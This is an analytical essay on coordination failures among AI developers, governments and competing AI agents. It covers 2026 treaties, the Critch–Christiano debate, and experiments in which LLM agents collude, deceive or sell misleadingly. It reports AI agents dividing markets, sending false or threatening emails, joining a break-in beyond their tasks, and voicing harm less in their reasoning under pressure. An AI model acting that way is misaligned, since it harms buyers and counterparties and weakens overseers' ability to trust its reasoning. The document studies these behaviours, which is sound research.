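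Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow the most advanced development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. No such body exists. By early December 2026, governments had produced the following:

| | Who is bound | To what | How others can check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks | The two governments, by their word | A dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | No method announced | Diplomatic friction |
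| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers, where a signatory admits them | Embarrassment |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use | Independent checks, not yet designed | None yet |
| UN framework | Nobody yet | Managing AI risks worldwide | Independent oversight, not yet designed | None yet |

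The United States and China matter most, because their companies build nearly all the leading models. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that they announced the dialogue and the incident channel after a summit in September. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but according to Voice of America (2026), no written statement from the talks included this.

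The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. A state that learns quickly about an accident on the other side is less likely to mistake it for an attack. But each government still decides what to report through the channel.

France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a signatory would find it hard to break. The two proposals came later. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a framework within a year, Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the United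 Kingdom would seek the Manchester Compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. In the speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked every country to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

A promise of "human control" is easy to sign because compliance is so hard to check. A government could claim to have kept its word by pointing to a reviewer who approves 1,200 actions an hour, since that reviewer is a human in the loop. A limit on chips or on computing for research is a more modest commitment, but inspectors would have something to count.

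### Ozone and missiles

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals resembles compute governance in some respects. A small number of companies made the chemicals, officials could count the tonnes produced, and members restricted trade with countries that did not join, much as export controls restrict trade in chips. But chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. An AI developer that slows down can sell more of its existing models, but a government that wants the most capable AI for its military has no substitute. Scientists can also detect violations of the protocol by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, one group found that emissions of a banned chemical were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Detecting heat from a data centre would not be enough to identify a secret training run, because every other use of the data centre also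 produces heat.

Arms control is the closer comparison because it involves rivals who fear each other. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. The inspectors only had to count the missiles, because a missile has only one use. The same chip can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, so inspectors need to see what it computes, which companies and armies consider secret. Inspecting for biological weapons is similarly difficult, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The 1972 convention against biological weapons provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

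The main penalty for breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was that the other side could withdraw. The United States did so in 2019, after accusing Russia of violations for years. New missiles take years to build and deploy, so a state that discovers a violation usually has time to respond. But leading AI companies are often only a few months apart, and a government that took years to prove a violation might find that the other side had already won the AI race.

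## Would obedient AI systems make coordination unnecessary?

Better advice from AI systems might make it easier for rivals to reach and police agreements. A government could ask a system how dangerous the race was, what the other side would accept and how to detect cheating. Some alignment researchers think that systems which honestly served their principals would prevent most of the disasters that others expect from competition. If these researchers are right, one-to-one alignment deserves most of the effort, and coordination remedies are mainly a stopgap.

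Critch met this objection after publishing the Production Web story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in March 2021. In the comments, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote that the companies' AI systems were simply not aligned with their own users and owners. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, agreed, as did Carl Shulman, who had co-written *Racing to the Precipice* and so took racing seriously.

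### What the shareholders wanted

Christiano argued that an aligned company system would automate and trade as fast as any other, because this makes its shareholders richer, but would hand over the proceeds when they asked. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. It would also warn its board about where things were heading. The story can end in extinction only if the systems at some point stop serving their owners, which is a failure of one-to-one alignment.

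Critch replied with the example of the boards that cancel their check-ins to keep up with rivals. The automated chief executive obeys that order, so Critch would call it highly, though not perfectly, aligned. Christiano would call it misaligned because, for him, a system that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

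Critch and Christiano were partly arguing about whether "aligned" is a matter of degree. Critch treats alignment as a quantity that researchers can raise but never bring to exactly 1, and points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This assumes that small errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. If the owners can still take back control, one error need not make the next one worse. Critch doubts that many imperfect systems would correct their own remaining faults. Researchers could test this by leaving a system unsupervised for increasingly long periods. Steady drift would support Critch, while a system that stayed on course, or stopped to ask for a check, would support Christiano.

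Another commenter thought the disagreement might be about how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, but if the team has to repeat much of the original training, Christiano's description fits better.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome. If every disaster counts as proof of misalignment, then "aligned systems don't cause disasters" is true by definition and uninformative. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have done what its users wanted, even if language models later caused great harm. Critch had similarly asked the commenters whether they could point to a particular bad decision or only to the ending. Christiano's criterion avoids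 this problem because owners can check in advance whether a system returns their money when they ask. The companies in the story would probably fail that check, since by the end nobody can stop them.

### What caution costs

Christiano also argued that people who care about things other than growth lose ground to ruthless competitors very slowly. He estimated that if a family reinvested 95% of its income while the average was 99%, its share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

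The loss is smaller if growth is proportional to saving. The family's growth rate is then 95/99 of the economy's, so the fraction of its original share that it keeps is

$$\frac{10{,}000^{95/99}}{10{,}000} = 10{,}000^{-4/99} \approx 0.69$$

and it loses about 31%. The same formula gives very different results for families that save less:

| Share of income the family reinvests | Fraction of its original share that it keeps |
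|---|---|
| 98% | 91% |
| 95% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 50% | 1% |

So the argument works only if caution is cheap. Christiano thinks it is, because keeping people safe and comfortable would take a small part of such a rich economy's income. He adds that taxes typically move far more income than this from high savers to low savers, and that war can take far more from either group.

The assumption of proportional growth also matters. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers an economy in which growth speeds up as output rises, so an early lead compounds. Suppose two countries start out equal, and each one's growth rate is proportional to both its output and its saving. When the country that saves 99% has grown 10,000-fold, the one that saves 95% has grown only about 25-fold. Forethought calls its basic scenario unrealistic in many respects, and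 trade is the first objection it examines. But if AI makes growth speed up in this way, a small loss from caution early on could determine who ends up with nearly everything.

Critch accepts that supporting people would cost little in the long run but worries about the early years. Christiano grants that caution could be expensive if one-to-one alignment turns out to be hard, because careful firms would then have to run slow tests and hold meetings. If this cut a firm's growth rate by a fifth, the firm would lose 37% of its share of the economy while the economy grew only tenfold. Christiano should therefore worry if aligned systems perform much worse than careless ones for a long time, and Critch should worry less if careful firms keep their customers for years. One later reviewer of the post expected careful firms to last longer than Critch allows, because big companies can stay inefficient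 for a long time and customers may turn against automation.

### Would governments bargain in time?

Shulman's argument concerned governments more than companies. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, and the AI and chip industries were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that an unregulated race was likely to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. A handful of powerful states could then force a slowdown, even a very expensive one. Shulman compared their motive to the fear that has kept nuclear powers from destroying each other. He thought climate policy was the wrong comparison because it requires leaders to make sacrifices for other people.

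Critch doubts that leaders would see the danger in time. Suppose countries A and B both want to preserve human values, but a business culture focused only on efficiency develops inside A. It makes A slightly more productive each year, and no single change is alarming enough to make the two governments negotiate. By the time A threatens to dominate B, A's leaders can no longer control that culture, and B copies it to keep up. If people gave up 1% of their remaining control at each of 100 such steps, they would end with about 37% of their original control without ever facing an obvious crisis.

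Christiano questioned why the efficient culture would win, pointing out that people who value human flourishing can reinvest their money too. Critch answered that cooperation is easier among processes with one simple goal, such as producing more, than among people with many conflicting goals. Christiano saw no reason for this, since an American widget maker that gave its methods to Chinese widget makers just because they all valued widgets would lose business to one that sold its methods.

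One version of the story in Critch's post works without special cooperation among the machines. Governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, and some countries relax their rules to attract those companies. Those countries' economies boom, and the stricter countries either follow or lose importance. This is ordinary competition for investment, and it makes Critch's case more plausible than the widget makers do. But a country that grows slowly doesn't go out of business as a firm does, so its government may have more room to refuse to relax its rules.

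In 2021, Critch put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. In the race to the bottom, two or more cultures keep reducing their control over AI, and the safety of what it does, until humanity involuntarily dies out. Both numbers were personal betting odds, and Critch would have given much higher ones three years earlier. Shulman gave no percentage. He conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

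Honest advice does not always favour restraint. In the two-firm game, an honest adviser would confirm that going fast is in its firm's interest. Advice could also settle a disagreement between two governments about the risk, by persuading both that it is high or that it is low. In the example of two sides that could build superintelligence, a mutual pause was the better choice only above a 10% chance of losing control. Convincing both governments that the chance was 20% would make a deal possible, but convincing them that it was 5% would remove the more cautious government's reason to pause.

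One side's trust in its own AI adviser doesn't prove to the other side that it has stopped. AI systems might help supply that proof. The AI Futures Project has imagined American and Chinese systems jointly designing a new one that puts enforcing a treaty above any later order. Kosoy likewise suggested that people could leave the design of cooperative AI to aligned systems, which would want to become cooperative if there were even a small chance that their peers would do the same. Critch, however, thinks bargaining is the skill that companies and states lack, and that people should study it now. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* gives a different reason not to leave the bargaining to AI systems. It argues that systems aligned with individual people inherit those people's conflicts, and that a settlement will hold only if the people affected accept the process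 that produced it, which requires democratic procedures.

Shulman has since argued that trusted advice would also make leaders easier to hold to account. Today a leader who ignores a warning can usually find an expert who disagreed with it. If AI advice had proved right for years, ignoring it would look more like falsifying a company's accounts. No government has such an adviser yet, so the vague international promises of 2026 are weak evidence on whether Shulman is right. Stronger evidence would come from how governments acted if they trusted their systems' forecasts. It would support his view if they accepted inspections they had previously refused, and count against it if they kept racing after a clear warning of catastrophe.

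His argument also depends on power staying concentrated. Shulman said the situation could change if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before anyone could stop them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a 2024 forum post, treats this spread as a likely result of solving alignment. Unless somebody uses the first powerful systems to prevent others from being built, obedient AI that can improve itself spreads to more and more owners, too many to reach a bargain, until a disaster occurs.

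### Loyal advisers with poor judgement

Critch's post also includes a story, "Flash War", in which two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. Each country sets its system to retaliate with its full arsenal if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, human operators watch the screens under orders to retaliate, and the ending is the same. More reliable detectors would help, but a false alarm is fatal only because each side relies on the threat of annihilation.

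One commenter rewrote the story so that nobody was disloyal or knowingly reckless. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but bad at judging conflict. The systems recommend, in good faith, threats that take effect automatically, and the leaders agree. Something triggers the threats, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He expected any AI powerful enough to run a nuclear arsenal to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk of war. The commenter answered that leaders might see a system excel at other tasks and assume it was equally good at this one, particularly if a rival was about to deploy its own. Leaders might also decide not to use a working off switch because they believed the system could fight better than they could.

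The commenter's account of the leaders is believable, given how readily people approve what a computer proposes. The systems' competence is harder to judge in advance. Forecasters earn trust through a record in which events they called 10% likely happened about one time in ten. Wars between great powers are too rare to provide such a record. Good forecasts of smaller crises would be some evidence for Shulman's view, as long as the systems made them before the crises happened.

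Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, study fights that an aligned system might start against its overseers' wishes. Their introduction, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives three routes to such a fight:

- People commit themselves to a design of AI that cannot prove its intentions to an opponent or guarantee that it will keep a deal.
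- AI systems unintentionally distort what their overseers want.
- A catastrophe leaves the overseers unable to correct a system that has misunderstood them.

In the first case, better obedience would come too late, because the leaders could no longer change the design. An observer would need to assess both how well the system follows orders and how easily leaders can reverse a decision to delegate.

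### Can aligned individuals form a harmful group?

Großmann's broader objection is that alignment does not carry over from individuals to groups. Suppose a government agency invites comments on a new rule and has the staff to read 1,000. In the past, writing a comment took an afternoon, so few people sent more than one. Now 500 organisations each ask an obedient AI system for 100 comments. Each system is aligned with its user, but the agency receives 50,000 comments, far more than it can read, and the consultation becomes useless to all the organisations.

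This happens because the organisations share a resource, the agency's attention, which they can all use for free. Making the systems more loyal would not help. The agency could limit the number of comments per organisation, but enforcing that limit would require some form of agent identity.

There is less evidence that alignment fails to carry over from individual agents to groups in more dangerous settings. Großmann cites several laboratory studies from 2026 in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than their members did alone, but acknowledges that none shows the members were perfectly aligned beforehand. The break-in at Hugging Face is also inconclusive because, according to METR, the agents knew that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Christiano could therefore count it as many simultaneous failures of one-to-one alignment. A fair test would check each agent against a standard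 set in advance, then observe how the agents behaved as a group.

Großmann also argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in every situation a system might face, and that even rare failures add up over millions of uses. These points count against a promise of complete safety, but Shulman claimed only that reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would eliminate most of the risk in stories like Critch's. An agency overwhelmed by comments is also a far smaller harm than human extinction. Großmann replies that in a complex society people can't tell in advance which small harms will grow into catastrophes. That may be true, but it gives no reason to expect any particular harm to grow, so it supports monitoring small harms more than it supports Critch's 10% figure.

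### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano's defence protects shareholders, but many people own no shares. When Critch mentioned workers who feel used by their employers, Christiano answered that the economy serves some people better than others, and that this is different from firms failing their owners. That distinction may not last if AI systems replace most workers.

In 2025 Jan Kulveit, David Krueger (Critch's co-author on *ARCHES*) and others called this danger *gradual disempowerment*. They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If it can raise most of its money from automated companies and have machines do its work, that reason weakens. The companies can then lobby for rules that favor automation, which reduces people's influence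 further. All this can happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone intending it.

The essay *liberty by design up to speed version* argues that people can currently stop a company, government or army by walking out, because these institutions need human labour. Once machines do the work, power may rest entirely with whoever commands them. A general with an obedient automated army doesn't need soldiers who agree with the order. Better one-to-one alignment could then even increase the danger, because it removes the possibility that the machines will refuse.

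Part of the answer is Christiano's point that voters could tax the owners of AI and distribute the proceeds, so that people would need neither jobs nor shares. But this would work only if voters kept their influence after governments stopped depending on their work. Oil states give a rough idea of what might happen. Many governments funded by oil are poorly accountable to their citizens, while Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that countries should settle how to share the income from AI while workers still have bargaining power. The fear of gradual disempowerment would become less convincing if governments kept expanding services for citizens while wages fell as a share of national income.

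### Which problem to solve first

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, concluded in 2021 that the Production Web story would not be very plausible if either alignment or coordination were much better. Critch agreed, but they differed over which problem the next researcher should work on. For technical work, Shah leaned slightly towards alignment.

Critch leaned the other way, because technology companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AI do what they want, while few people worry about how those companies will bargain with one another. Critch said this view would change if the largest companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. Christiano replied that trying is not enough, since the companies in Critch's own story try hard and fail.

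Shulman was sceptical of technical research on cooperation between AI systems, since smart, aligned systems could do that research themselves. But he thought the more important coordination problems probably came earlier, among the people still developing the technology. At that stage, companies have to decide whether to release a system before they know it is aligned, and they don't yet have the trustworthy advisers Shulman hopes for.

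## Evidence from experiments and from financial markets

Critch, Christiano and Shulman argued mostly from imagined cases. Researchers can now put AI agents into simulated markets and change either the agents or the rules they trade under. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* observes that research on dishonest market agents mostly diagnoses the problem or edits the model, rather than changing the marketplace's incentives. Several recent experiments do change the incentives.

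### Two firms that divide a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put two AI agents in charge of competing firms that both make products A and B. Each round, the agents decide how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total supply rises. The agents see the last 30 rounds and keep notes, but cannot talk to each other. They are told to maximise long-run profit.

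Firms in such a market can gain by dividing it between them. The experiment builds on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which each product sold for $100 - Q/2$ dollars, where $Q$ was the total supply of that product. In one version, firm 1 could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and firm 2 had the opposite costs. If each firm makes the best choice given the other's output, together they produce about 73 units of each product, sell them at about $63 and earn about $1,444 each. If each firm makes only the product it can make for less, it sells 60 units at $70 and earns $1,800. Each firm then earns about $356 more a round, while buyers pay higher prices and get fewer units. The language models in the 2024 study reached this arrangement without being prompted to collude.

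Better one-to-one alignment would not help the buyers here, because the owners asked for profit and got it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore left the models alone and compared three regimes:

- *No rules:* the agents only pursue profit.
- *Written prohibition:* a notice in each agent's prompt forbids collusion, market division and artificially low output, and warns that someone may be monitoring.
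- *Enforced sanctions:* a program checks every round for signs of collusion. It starts with a warning, then fines a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit (at least $200), and can finally suspend it. A firm that returns to competing can earn relief.

The experiment paired each of three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a copy of itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings ran 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. Each run received a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), depending on how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded competitive levels.

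| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. Grok-4 Fast colluded less with it (its mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40), but GPT-5 Mini colluded more (2.93 to 3.60). Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. If sanctions had no effect, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 2 in 64, or about 3%.

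As in the two-firm game, the expected penalty must at least equal the gain from breaking the rule. With the numbers above, the gain is $356 and the lowest fine is 35% of $1,800, or $630. That fine is enough if it follows at least 57% of the rounds in which the firms collude. But the threat alone was rarely enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

Some features of the experiment favoured the sanctions. The prohibition was only a prompt, so the experiment didn't test values that developers train into a model. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were also testing their own framework, and they chose the penalties in pilot runs. The program checked for specialisation and concentration, which also determined the score, and it sent agents notices to diversify. Two firms could score well by diversifying, even if they produced too little of everything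 and buyers overpaid. Profits did fall, but fines may account for part of the drop.

The program that handled enforcement also had a record of which firm had made every unit, and no firm could hide output or refuse to pay. A regulator of real AI agents would need agent identity and reliable logs to enforce rules nearly as well, so the experiment also partly supports delegation remedies.

### Damages, warnings and wording

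Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured prices directly, which avoids the problem of firms that diversify but still overcharge. Two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for rival sellers over 300 rounds. Garra scored the result as

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{p} - p^N}{p^M - p^N}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average price, $p^N$ the competitive price and $p^M$ the price a monopolist would charge. A score of 0 therefore means competition and 1 means monopoly.

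Without a regulator, the score was 0.57. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market cut it to 0.24, and deducting expected damages for past overcharging cut it to 0.08. With the deductions, the agents saw only their reduced profits, and they wrote nothing in their notes that clearly showed they had noticed a regulator. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. Garra ran each condition only seven times, and the simulated regulator knew the exact competitive price, which a real one would have to estimate.

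These scores come from agents instructed not to undermine profitability. When the agents were told instead that lower prices usually sell more, the score was −0.17 even without a regulator. Changing one sentence in the prompt thus had a larger effect than the damages. Careful wording therefore passes Test A, but it fails Test B because that sentence also lowered the sellers' profits, which gives an owner little reason to include it.

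Rules can also become less effective when competition is most intense. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers' warrants, a kind of guarantee, kept deception near zero when sellers faced higher fees or heavy debts. But in a price war, deception rose to about the same level as in a market that relied on reputation alone.

### Moloch's Bargain

Competition can also change the AI systems, because companies train them on whatever wins customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for US politicians and social media posts about news articles. For each task, 20 simulated people chose between two versions, and El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of them preferred. A second training method also taught the model to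 predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou always instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts.

Most kinds of bad behaviour became more common. El and Zou's headline figures are relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation on social media. The absolute rates are much less dramatic. The ranges below cover the two training methods:

| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
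|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27–1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41–2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 6.97–7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69% | 29.87–30.01% | 23.02% | 24.45–24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 3.97–4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53–6.64% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60% | 1.69–1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24–1.37% |

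Qwen's misrepresentations rose from about nine in 1,024 pitches to between 13 and 15. Llama's disinformation on social media fell under both training methods. The test for disinformation was also strict, because it counted any post with a number that wasn't in the source, such as one that gave 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78.

The link between winning and lying is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Training increased misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches but raised their win rate by at most half a percentage point. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, misrepresentation and populism rose again. Disinformation in elections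 stayed about the same on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

Human buyers preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But neither the human nor the simulated buyers could return a product that did not match its description. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims, which would reduce the reward for making them.

### Other experiments on competing agents

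In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid for contracts and revised their own strategies gradually became more deceptive, although no one had told them to deceive. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the agents did not know how the market paid them, but where using less computation was profitable, they came to use less and became less accurate. This resembles Critch's agent-agnostic processes, because selection in the market produced the change without any agent aiming at it.

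Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied competition between models that received no further training. In 20 simulated years of trading, 13 leading models ran rival vending-machine businesses and sent each other 2,583 emails. An AI judge, backed by checks against the simulation's records, classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email when its stock was low or when the other agent had recently sent it one. Falling revenue had no clear effect, and more capable models did not behave worse.

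About 65% of these emails were false statements of fact, and many may have been mistakes. The researchers had summaries of the agent's reasoning for 218 misaligned emails, and only 33 of those summaries confirmed a bad intention. All 137 false claims about payments contradicted a bank ledger the agent could have checked. Requiring agents to check the ledger before writing about a payment would be an easy delegation remedy, and most owners would want it. Collusion, which accounted for about 21% of the misaligned emails, is different because it can benefit the owners on both sides.

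### Training values into the competitors

A prompt is a weak way to give a model values, so a fairer test would train them in. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o: a "rational" one that serves its own interests and a "moral" one that also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both then set prices in a two-seller market like Garra's.

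When the instructions encouraged high prices, the original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price. The rational version charged less and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. When the instructions encouraged competition, the rational version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged well below it. The moral version's prices changed least between the two sets of instructions, so training made its behaviour more stable than the original model's. However, a seller that charges less than the competitive price could raise its profit by charging more, so an owner under pressure would have a reason to replace the moral version with the rational one.

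In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) studied the opposite danger, a price war that ruins the sellers. Five firms sold the same product for a simulated year, and each customer bought from the cheapest firm they could see. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt, but none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Karten and colleagues then prompted some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. The prompt worked when customers saw only one firm. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed even when all of them had it.

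Training worked better. Karten and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for keeping the market healthy, and gradually reduced the number of firms that had this aim. The training also helped the model's untrained rivals, whose survival rose from 0% to 68%.

This is the best evidence in these studies that changing the systems can calm competition, but the test was easy. Between 84% and 99% of the trained firms survived, so the value they were trained on also benefited their owners. A firm that spends money to reduce noise for its neighbours gets no such benefit. The rivals were fixed copies of the original model, so they could not learn to exploit a competitor that refused to cut its prices. The trained firms also kept prices at about twice the cost of the goods, which Karten and colleagues call stability but a competition authority might see as close to the collusion that Garra and Bracale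 Syrnikov tried to stop.

Training may also hold up poorly when an agent is told that its survival is at stake. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), alignment-trained models invested in internet memes. Under low pressure, they acknowledged the harm in harmful content before choosing it. When the instructions framed the game as a matter of survival, they kept choosing such content at elevated rates but mentioned the harm less in their reasoning. An overseer who relied on the reasoning logs would have less warning.

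### The flash crash

Stock markets offer a longer record. Firms there have let software trade against software for decades, and regulators have tried several remedies, many of them prompted by the flash crash of 6 May 2010. US share prices were already falling that afternoon amid worries about Greek government debt. According to the two federal market regulators' joint report of September 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm. It used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of similar size had taken more than five hours.

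High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then tried to sell them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's algorithm responded by selling faster. The futures price fell more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

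By then the panic had spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems paused because prices were moving so sharply, which left hardly any buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices were back to normal by 3 pm.

The fund company's instruction did not depend on price, so the crash was partly a failure of delegation. Yet the other firms' systems mostly did what their owners wanted. A firm protects itself by selling quickly or leaving the market, and the danger came from many firms doing so at once. Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors analysed the futures records and reported in 2017 that the most active high-speed traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Nearly five years after the crash, US prosecutors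 charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he intended to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but researchers dispute how much these orders contributed to the crash.

### Checks and records

Two of the reforms that followed are delegation remedies. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and to block any that exceed set limits or look like mistakes. These *pre-trade risk checks* help when a firm's software does something the firm never wanted, if the firm sets them up properly, which Knight Capital did not do. It also failed to install new code on one of its eight servers, and in August 2012 that server sent out millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

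The checks partly worked in a British case from 2022. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. The trader clicked past a pop-up that contained 711 warnings, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The hard limits stopped far more of the order than the request for human approval did. But such limits would probably not have prevented the 2010 sale, which the fund company intended and could afford.

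The *consolidated audit trail* is a single record of orders in US shares and options, designed to link each order to the customer behind it. The SEC called for it in 2012, after regulators had needed almost five months to reconstruct one afternoon of trading. Firms began reporting to it only in 2020. SEC staff used it in their 2021 report on the surge in GameStop shares, so it does help investigators. There is little evidence on whether it prevents crashes, partly because outside researchers cannot use the data. It has also raised the same privacy concerns that critics have about agent IDs, and in February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring firms to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers.

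### Halts and the reward for speed

Price bands and trading halts apply to every firm, so no firm loses business to a rival by pausing. Since 2013, US exchanges have blocked trades at prices too far from the share's average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5%. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes.

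Studies of these halts give mixed results. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found in 2019 that pauses on the Nasdaq exchange helped traders find a new price, but increased volatility and the cost of trading afterwards. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. This made it harder for traders to bring the funds' prices back into line with the shares. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within days, after investors appeared to rush to sell before trading stopped. The US market halted four times in March 2020 and didn't reach the next threshold, a 13% fall, on any of those days, but no one can say how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

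A trading halt pauses the race between traders but doesn't remove the reward for being fastest. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed removing much of that reward through *frequent batch auctions*. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them all at one price, so that being a millionth of a second faster would rarely matter. They studied the brief moments when the prices of index futures and a fund tracking the same index diverged, which let the fastest trader make a safe profit. Between 2005 and 2011, as firms spent heavily on speed, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 thousandths of a second to seven, but the profit from each barely changed.

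Later research supports the diagnosis. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill found in 2022 that such races accounted for about a fifth of trading in the largest London shares, and estimated that ending them would cut the cost of liquidity, which investors pay when they trade, by 17%. In a laboratory experiment published in 2020, Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas found that under batch auctions participants spent less on speed, and trading was cheaper and more stable.

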